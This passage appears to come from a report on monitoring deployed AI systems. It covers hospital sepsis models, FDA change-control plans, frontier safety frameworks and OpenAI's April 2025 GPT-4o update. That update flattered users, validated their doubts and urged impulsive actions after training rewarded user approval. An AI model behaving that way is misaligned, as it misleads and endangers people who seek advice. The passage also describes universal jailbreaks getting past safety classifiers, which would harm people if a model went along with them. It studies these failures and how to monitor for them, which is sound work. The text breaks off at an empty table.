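A hospital that adopted the original model relied on at least four assumptions, even if no one wrote them down. The table lists a monitoring item for each assumption at an imaginary hospital. The thresholds are examples, and a real hospital would have to choose its own.

| Assumption | Indicator and alarm threshold | Frequency | Owner | Response |
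|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our patients resemble those the supplier tested | Local AUC more than 0.05 below the bottom of the supplier's range | Before launch, then quarterly | Lead data scientist | Tune the model, or keep its alerts hidden |
| The supplier means the same thing by sepsis | Doctors disagree with the sepsis label in more than 10 of 100 charts | Before launch, then yearly | Head of the sepsis programme | Rescore the model with the hospital's own definition |
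| Alerts arrive before clinicians already know | Fewer than half of true alerts precede the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture | Monthly | Senior emergency physician | Change the threshold, or stop the alerts on that ward |
| Staff can handle the alerts | More than 5 false alerts for each true one | Weekly | Director of nursing | Send alerts to a dedicated team, or raise the threshold |

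The Michigan figures would have set off at least two of these alarms. The AUC of 0.63 is 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range, and there were about seven false alerts for each true one. The timing alarm would probably have gone off too, because only about a fifth of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged (183 of roughly 850) were ones clinicians might have missed.

One month of running the model in silent mode, where it calculates scores but nobody sees them, would have shown that it was performing well below the supplier's figure. Michigan Medicine had about 3,700 hospitalisations a month, some 260 of them with sepsis. By a standard approximation, that is enough to estimate an AUC of 0.63 to within about 0.04. A small hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month would need about a year to reach the same precision, so it might do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

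An overall AUC can hide large differences between groups of patients. At Tufts, a single threshold caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The 35% is a rough estimate because the younger group had 54 cases, but a hospital with many young patients would still want to know it before launch.

Stanford Medicine (2023) describes a similar local check of a different product, a supplier's model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. The supplier had counted predictions made at any time before the event. Stanford's team judged that a warning less than six hours ahead would leave too little time to respond, so it tested predictions made 6 to 18 hours ahead. The AUC was 0.71, below the supplier's figure. The team still used the model but simplified its output to make it easier for care teams to interpret.

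### Monitoring plans written at approval

Stanford Health Care now decides what to monitor before it adopts an AI tool. Its governance group assesses usefulness, ethical impacts and "ongoing monitoring needs", according to Stanford Health Care's *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably*. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework for its monitoring plans. Each plan states which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change and what that person should do. Monitoring items in the benefits agency's table have similar parts.

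The framework has three categories. System integrity covers whether the software runs without errors and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have disrupted it. Performance covers whether the output remains accurate as medical practice changes. Impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. A sepsis model could pass on integrity and performance but fail on impact if its alerts gave doctors no new information.

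*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plans work in ChatEHR, Stanford's system for running language models on patient records. ChatEHR includes seven automations, which are fixed tasks such as finding patients who may be eligible for hospice care. Each new automation has a test set with answers that clinicians have checked. The team reruns that test whenever a provider updates or withdraws the underlying model, and uses the results to decide whether to switch models. The team also periodically pulls the same patients' records again and compares them with the originals, which can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how staff write notes.

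The performance measures differ with the job:

| Automation | Performance | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hospice eligibility | Clinicians agreed with 81% of the results they rated | 20% of confirmed patients referred to inpatient hospice care |
| Joint care for surgical patients | Clinicians agreed with 77.9% | The service saw 50% of confirmed candidates |
| Surgical infection screening | Target: a trained reviewer confirms 10% of flagged cases | Not stated |

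The infection target is lower than the 12% that looked poor for the Epic model. It can still be reasonable, because the hospital designed this tool as a broad first screen for trained reviewers, and a false flag takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt anyone at a bedside. Epic had a fair point that the right threshold depends on who receives the alert. A risk assessment should identify the recipients before anyone sets the threshold.

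Clinicians' agreement with flagged cases doesn't provide information about patients the tool never flagged. Stanford's test sets can help, but only if they include enough of these patients and the team keeps the sets up to date. Shah and colleagues also say that some automations have no performance figure because they went live before the hospital collected this feedback consistently. A later decline in their performance would be harder to prove.

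ChatEHR's chat window is harder to monitor because doctors can ask it anything. In a pilot, the team checked 447 of its summaries against patients' records and found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. The team presented the findings to the hospital's executives in August 2025, and they approved a wider launch the next month. By December, the same check on 719 summaries gave an average of 2.33. Measuring the same thing before and after approval lets the reviewer see whether the risk they accepted has changed. The paper does not give an error rate at which Stanford would withdraw the summaries, and an average of more than two unsupported claims leaves a lot for a busy doctor to catch. User ratings would be a weak substitute for this check because only about 5% of users give any.

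The seven automations were all in routine use when Shah and colleagues wrote, so they are examples of monitoring systems that the hospital kept. An earlier pilot that drafted shift summaries for nurses did worse, with only one in eight usable without heavy reworking of the instructions and data. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, said in January 2026 that part of the challenge is to identify unsuccessful uses quickly and end them. He also said that Stanford has no chief AI officer because making AI work is not one person's job. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the necessary skills, but the plan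 should still specify which of them can switch the model off.

Most hospitals have far fewer resources than Stanford, which has its own data scientists. The systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024, mostly without continuous checks for drift. A clinical informatics specialist interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that his institution had started with one check a year.

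Even an occasional check can find something important. Penn Medicine in Philadelphia used an algorithm to predict which cancer patients were likely to die, so that doctors would talk with them about their care. A routine check found that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic. The study's lead author told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt that conversation (*Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*). As at the benefits agency, complaints would probably not have revealed the problem. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) says more generally that hospitals have traditionally relied on clinicians, patients and families to notice safety problems, and that AI risks are hard to detect that way.

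### When treatment changes the outcome

Monitoring a prediction is difficult because the records will show a false alarm if doctors act on an alert and prevent the event it predicted. The benefits agency did not face this problem.

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients to predict emergency transfers to intensive care, and 60 would need a transfer if nobody intervened. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of those 40 transfers. The hospital then records 20 transfers among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest. As a result, 20% of alerts appear correct instead of 40%, and sensitivity appears to be 50% instead of 67%. A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse, and a hospital that trusted these figures might stop using a model that was helping to prevent transfers.

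With sepsis, the error can also go the other way. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which makes it more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version launched and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one. Tufts avoided the problem by running the new model in silent mode, so clinicians never saw the scores and couldn't react to them. A hospital can do the same before launch, but doing it afterwards would mean giving up the benefit of the alerts.

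*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reviews several remedies. A hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This gives an unbiased estimate, but it becomes hard to justify ethically once staff depend on the alerts. The hospital could instead track deaths or other outcomes, but those also change with the seasons, new treatments and how much staff trust the model. Adding treatment as a model input works only if the model accounts for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, which is rarely true. It can even make matters worse, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

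Their own proposal is to estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (events prevented / number of alerts)

In the example, this gives 20/100 + 20/100, the correct 40%. Estimating the number prevented is hard because the hospital has to know how well the treatment works for the patients who received it before and after launch, and it can't test whether it has accounted for every relevant difference between them. The correction worked in simulations, where the researchers knew the right answer. It applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or encounter, which rules out a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

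*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how to avoid the problem by building a model that predicts what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Randomised trials provide the best data for this. Ordinary hospital records can also work, but they need the same difficult adjustment for differences between treated and untreated patients.

A hospital could still use a simpler measure, the share of unflagged patients who develop sepsis, and investigate if it rises. Ansari and colleagues show that prevented events do not distort this share as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. That condition fails if staff start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. The measure also can't show whether the alerts are right, so the hospital would still need the alert-load item from the earlier table.

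### Planned changes and the FDA

A hospital can monitor a supplier's model, but usually only the supplier can rebuild it. In the US, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change, which could mean repeated reviews for software it expects to retrain. In December 2022, Congress allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in the plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

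In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Retraining on new patients might fit within such a plan, while a new medical purpose would normally need another review, so the plan serves partly as a list of what triggers reassessment. A hospital still needs to check updates locally, because a new version can perform better on average but worse on that hospital's patients.

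Many AI tools that need monitoring after launch seem to have no plan for it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan. They argue for tests with stated error rates, similar to the agency's calculation of how often its alarm would go off by chance.

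In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which metrics to use, where the data should come from, how to detect a decline and what should trigger a response. Comments closed that December. The request itself placed no new duties on manufacturers or hospitals.

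## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, and made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Unlike the hospitals that bought the Epic Sepsis Model, which had a performance figure to check, OpenAI had no figure for sycophancy when it released the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

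OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to notice the fault and apply a first fix, and two more to remove it.

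OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. It promised better training and wider testing but did not describe the checks before release. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

### What changed in training

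OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, newer data and improvements to memory, the information ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

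Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without being better. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company offered it only a week after the release and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

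### The checks before release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on its ChatGPT updates. One was an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
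| Expert impressions, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff | Some worried about tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

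OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm caused by users with bad intentions. ChatGPT can also flatter a user with no bad intentions into a bad decision, and that user may well enjoy the conversation. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve, so approval would probably have gone up even if the answers had only become more flattering. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it trained its chatbot to be thanked and then counted thanks as evidence of correct advice.

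### A question, an indicator and a rule

A harm can get past a risk assessment because nobody asked about it, nobody measured it, or nobody had decided what to do with weak evidence of it.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. However, nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for it. OpenAI had also paid too little attention to how people now used the product. It wrote afterwards that people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more often than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Flattery could do far more harm when someone asks about a plan to cut off their family than when they ask about a poem. An assessment that left out such uses would have underestimated the severity of sycophancy even if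 it estimated its likelihood correctly.

OpenAI had no indicator for sycophancy because none of its release tests measured it. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. A usable test could have been simple. Staff could have asked the model a few hundred questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and counted how often the model gave in. They could then have compared that count with the previous version's.

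OpenAI also lacked a rule for acting on a weak signal. Some testers felt uneasy about the update, but its metrics were good and OpenAI chose to release it. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

A tester's unease should be a reason to investigate a release, but not always to stop it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they often had, their unease was poor evidence. Under a better rule, testers would write down what bothered them, and the release would wait a few days while someone turned the description into a test. That delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI itself expected the update to be fairly subtle.

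A longer assessment form would have fixed little of this. OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy, and writing more about it would not have given anyone a metric to check or the authority to delay the release.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws could block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was rough measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases and said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update, so a business whose staff relied on ChatGPT would have had to notice the change for itself.

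OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, released in August 2025, includes a section on sycophancy with evidence that the company had kept part of this promise. On a fixed set of conversations that could provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also graded a random sample of live answers in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

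The live figures are more useful evidence because they come from real conversations and measure sycophancy instead of approval, but they still depend on the grader. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, which could recreate the problem with the thumbs ratings. If similar graders produced both the reward and the test result, the model may have learned to avoid what they label as flattery while keeping subtler forms. Regular human grading of a small random sample would help detect that.

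Little public information is available about sycophancy in OpenAI's models after August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no sycophancy score, and neither do the safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's models. OpenAI may well run the tests without publishing the results, but an outside reviewer cannot tell from these reports whether sycophancy has gone up or down since GPT-5.

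The rollback removed only the sycophancy that the update had added to GPT-4o. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then it was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusional behaviour. OpenAI had intended to retire it in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, a court has since coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. The company promised to handle the cases with care, transparency and respect.

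### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI took longer to make emotional reliance and mental crisis part of its release tests, but has since reported on them more regularly. *Helping people when they need it most* named both, along with sycophancy, as areas OpenAI was working on. OpenAI published the first figures on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

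OpenAI first wrote detailed guides describing the signs of each problem and good and bad replies. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. The company then estimated how often the signs appear in live traffic. It compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models using live traffic, automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations per topic, and clinicians' ratings. The table gives the percentage fall in replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines or that clinicians judged undesirable. The automated figures are calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published.

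| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in bad replies, automated tests | about 90% | about 60% | about 95% |
| Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |

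(The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan.)

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Some people belong to more than one group. The figures can't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress, since some people in any population this large will be in crisis.

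User and message shares are easy to confuse. Someone who sends 200 messages in a week and mentions a suicide plan in one of them counts fully towards the user share but adds very little to the message share. heise's *ChatGPT* reported the 0.15% of users as 0.15% of conversations. It also reasonably objected that OpenAI had compared the new model with different predecessors without explaining why. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two rows use the August version of GPT-5. A footnote in OpenAI's post identifies the August version as the baseline for live traffic but doesn't explain the difference.

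The automated results probably exaggerate the improvement for another reason. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw bad replies from its existing models. A new model that was no better overall, but failed on different conversations, would still score higher on that set. The August model's 27% pass rate on mental health therefore doesn't mean it mishandled 73% of such conversations in real use, and OpenAI warns against reading the scores that way.

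The clinicians are a more independent check, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were bad, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. They presumably disagree partly about what good care looks like, which a larger sample would not resolve.

### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI's estimates also depend on an automated detector. It has the same weakness as the benefits agency's LLM judge, but the signs it looks for are up to a hundred times rarer than the agency's errors. Suppose that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, which is 100 in a million. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of other messages would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones.

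The agency's correction is also more sensitive to small errors when cases are this rare. If the false-flag rate is really 0.12% and the company believes it is 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 0.032%, more than three times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Its post does not give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate a range for either the 0.07% or the 0.15% estimate.

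Comparing two versions of a model is even harder, because only a fraction of these already rare messages get bad replies. Suppose an A/B test collects a million messages for each version. About 500 of each million would show signs of suicidal thinking. If the old version answered 3% of those badly (an invented rate), it would give 15 bad replies, and a new version that was a third worse would give about 20. A difference of five could easily be due to chance, so the test could not distinguish the two versions.

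OpenAI therefore also tests models offline on difficult conversations, where failures are common enough to compare. These tests can show that one model handles hard cases worse than another, but not how many users are affected. Sycophancy is easier to measure in live use because it is common enough to appear in a random sample.

### Standard tests, and a worse result before launch

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first scores, including for the August model, which launched before the tests existed and was tested later.

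In November, the new tests showed that the next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced. Live measurements also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence because the A/B tests were small and bad replies were rare. OpenAI released the model, said it was investigating and continued the measurements after launch, when more traffic would make them more precise.

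By spring 2026, OpenAI was also testing models with simulated users who push for a bad answer over a long conversation. In the August 2026 update, the share of replies that complied with policy in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI called the fall statistically significant but launched the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in live trials. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It had made the same promise in May in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

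As in April 2025, OpenAI let good results from a live trial outweigh a warning. This decision was better informed, because OpenAI used the live trial to look for the harm itself instead of user approval. OpenAI also published the bad result, and the new model still scored higher on the self-harm test than any version before June 2026.

Even so, the reassurance depends on the size of the trial, which OpenAI does not give. In the million-message example, a tripling from 15 bad replies to 45 would be obvious. In a trial a tenth of that size, the expected count would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and an alarm set at 4 would miss the change about a third of the time. In discussing the result, OpenAI also doesn't say how large a fall would have stopped the launch. It now has the question and the indicator for self-harm, but its rule for conflicting evidence is still unclear to outsiders. A month later,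 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

Outside critics have also objected to the tests themselves. Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what its benchmarks contain beyond names such as "mental health". OpenAI partly answers this complaint in its reports, which explain that the tests use difficult cases and that their error rates don't represent normal traffic. Test questions can leak into training data, which is a reason to keep them private, but a weaker reason to withhold the grading rules.

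The newsletter writer thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that the mental health tests measure only whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. The October ratings partly address this, because clinicians judged whether replies were desirable, but they too rated only the text of the reply. Finding out what happened to users afterwards would require something like the benefits agency's follow-up calls, which would be far more intrusive for people in crisis.

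### Summaries of use that protect privacy

All of these measurements involve private conversations, which providers have developed ways to study without having staff read them one by one. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model records the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups conversations with similar records, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few people, and a final automated check screens for any remaining private information. Analysts normally see only the groups and their sizes.

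A summary like this can reveal uses that the risk assessment missed. If OpenAI had watched the share of personal advice grow during 2024 and early 2025, it could have treated that growth as a reassessment trigger and asked earlier how sycophancy would affect those users. The benefits agency could summarize its 20,000 weekly conversations in the same way and learn, for example, that people had started asking about debt.

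Such a summary might still have missed the April update. A group called "advice about relationships" could look the same before and after the release, because its title describes what users ask about, not how well the model answers. Someone would have to suspect excessive agreement in advance and instruct the summarising model to note it. The minimum group size can also hide rare harms. By OpenAI's estimate, a sample of a million users would contain at most about 700 with signs of psychosis or mania. A system that dropped groups of fewer than 1,000 people would omit them or merge them into a broader group such as stress.

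Another method uses past conversations to test a model before release. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply and graded the results automatically. It estimated, for instance, that about 0.056% of replies might break its harassment policy before other safeguards applied. No user has to see the bad replies, so the sample can be much larger than in a cautious A/B test. If the grading had included a label for sycophancy, this method could probably have caught the April problem.

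OpenAI calls the method experimental and reports that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It suspects that removing personal details led the grader to mark some true statements as fabricated. Because the new model writes only the last reply, the method would probably miss harm that builds up as a user and a model encourage each other over many turns.

Danger that develops across several conversations is harder to detect without information about the individual. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries that carry relevant context from earlier conversations into later ones, so far only for self-harm and harm to others. These summaries may help ChatGPT respond to a particular person in danger, which Clio cannot do because its groups are anonymous, but they require the company to keep sensitive notes about that person. A provider that uses them as a control should therefore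 state in its risk assessment who can read the notes and how long it keeps them.

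## How AI developers' safety frameworks connect severe risks to monitoring

OpenAI launched its August 2026 update despite a worse self-harm result, and outsiders could not tell how bad a result would have stopped the launch. For the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, developers have promised to set that threshold in advance, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models.) At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies committed to publishing these frameworks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. A framework is a company-wide policy that lists the severe risks the company tracks, the test results that require stronger protection, and what that protection has to achieve.

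### A threshold for the risk and a threshold for the control

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how these frameworks are meant to tie safeguards to risk. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a test of dangerous knowledge. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a threshold of its own. If the company can't meet the control threshold, it should pause development or deployment until it can. It also needs to argue why that level of control keeps the residual risk below the maximum it is willing to accept.

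Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains numbers that fit this scheme, although Anthropic doesn't use these labels. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group could use the internet, and another had access to a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protection was 2.8 times.

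Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but its score had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Even if the 25% were exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0. Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger protection, so it applied it. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points, which puts its ratio at 2.1 at most, and it kept the basic safeguards. (Anthropic also used other tests in both decisions.)

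The stronger protection includes classifiers, automated filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Their main weakness is universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get past the filters on almost any question. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It said it would consider costly fixes if they turned out to be far more common, so the prediction works as a control threshold.

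An average like this doesn't show how long each gap lasts. Anthropic's argument depends on an amateur needing guidance for weeks or months, so a single gap of 36 days would be much worse than 36 separate one-day gaps. A limit on the longest gap would match the argument better.

Companies also need to check the two kinds of indicator at different times. They can test a model's knowledge before release and again when the model changes. But a safeguard can weaken while the model stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. Companies therefore have to measure the control indicator while the model is in use.

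### What twelve frameworks commit to

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions, weighted them within each dimension, and gave each dimension a quarter of the total score. Anthropic's 34%, for instance, is the average of its scores on the four dimensions, which were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

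| | Median | Highest score | Score for combining every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The lowest overall score was Cohere's 8%. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, even the combined best practices reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. A company can't show that its thresholds are in the right place if it hasn't said how much risk is too much.

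Monitoring after release is part of the risk treatment score, which was 21% for the typical company. Meta's framework made more detailed commitments to monitoring than Google DeepMind's, which relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, so companies that base their monitoring on these frameworks would mostly look for known dangers.

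Developers can also remove thresholds from their frameworks. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

These scores measure published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. A framework can also earn points for having a threshold that is far too high. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and SaferAI helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. The ranking is therefore less informative than the low scores on risk tolerance, which anyone can check against the documents.

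Developers have a reasonable defence. Stelling and colleagues scored them against a standard from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which had decades of accidents to learn from, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and were written for narrow systems. Anthropic says it finds test scores hard to convert into risk because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and it has to test on substitutes for the dangerous task.

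Some frameworks have changed since the evaluation. Anthropic (2026) released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It updated the policy again in May. According to *Section 2*, a summary of one of the company's model reports, version 3 puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This approach suits the uncertainty in a result like 2.53 against 2.8, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken its own rule.

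### What the EU, California and New York require

Developers wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but laws now refer to them. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, separate from its duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software. A provider can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) and supplying its framework to the EU AI Office.

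Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories must keep gathering evidence after release, for example from user feedback, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), and give independent evaluators access to the model. Most usefully, a signatory must write down why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory must update its report to the AI Office. Even if none occurs, it generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

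California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have fewer requirements for monitoring and rely more on publication and incident reports.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Supplied to the AI Office | Published | Published |
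| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

New York's RAISE Act will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, such as "we may consider pausing", that are hard to violate.

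If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March, it would have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The earlier report would give the state more time to react but would probably contain less about the cause. Either deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident, which depends on its monitoring. California defines a critical incident mostly by the harm that results, so a safeguard failure that hurt no one would probably not qualify, even if it lasted for months.

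Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September models, describes a single compliance framework that covers both California's law and the EU Code. The company's separate risk reports focus on the dangers it considers most serious.

### The assumptions behind one "very low" rating

Anthropic's February report rates the catastrophic risk from its models helping someone produce a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". This rating describes residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic says its argument for this rating depends on several key assumptions, and it lists what it monitors. The table pairs each check with the assumption it tests.

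| Assumption | Check | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
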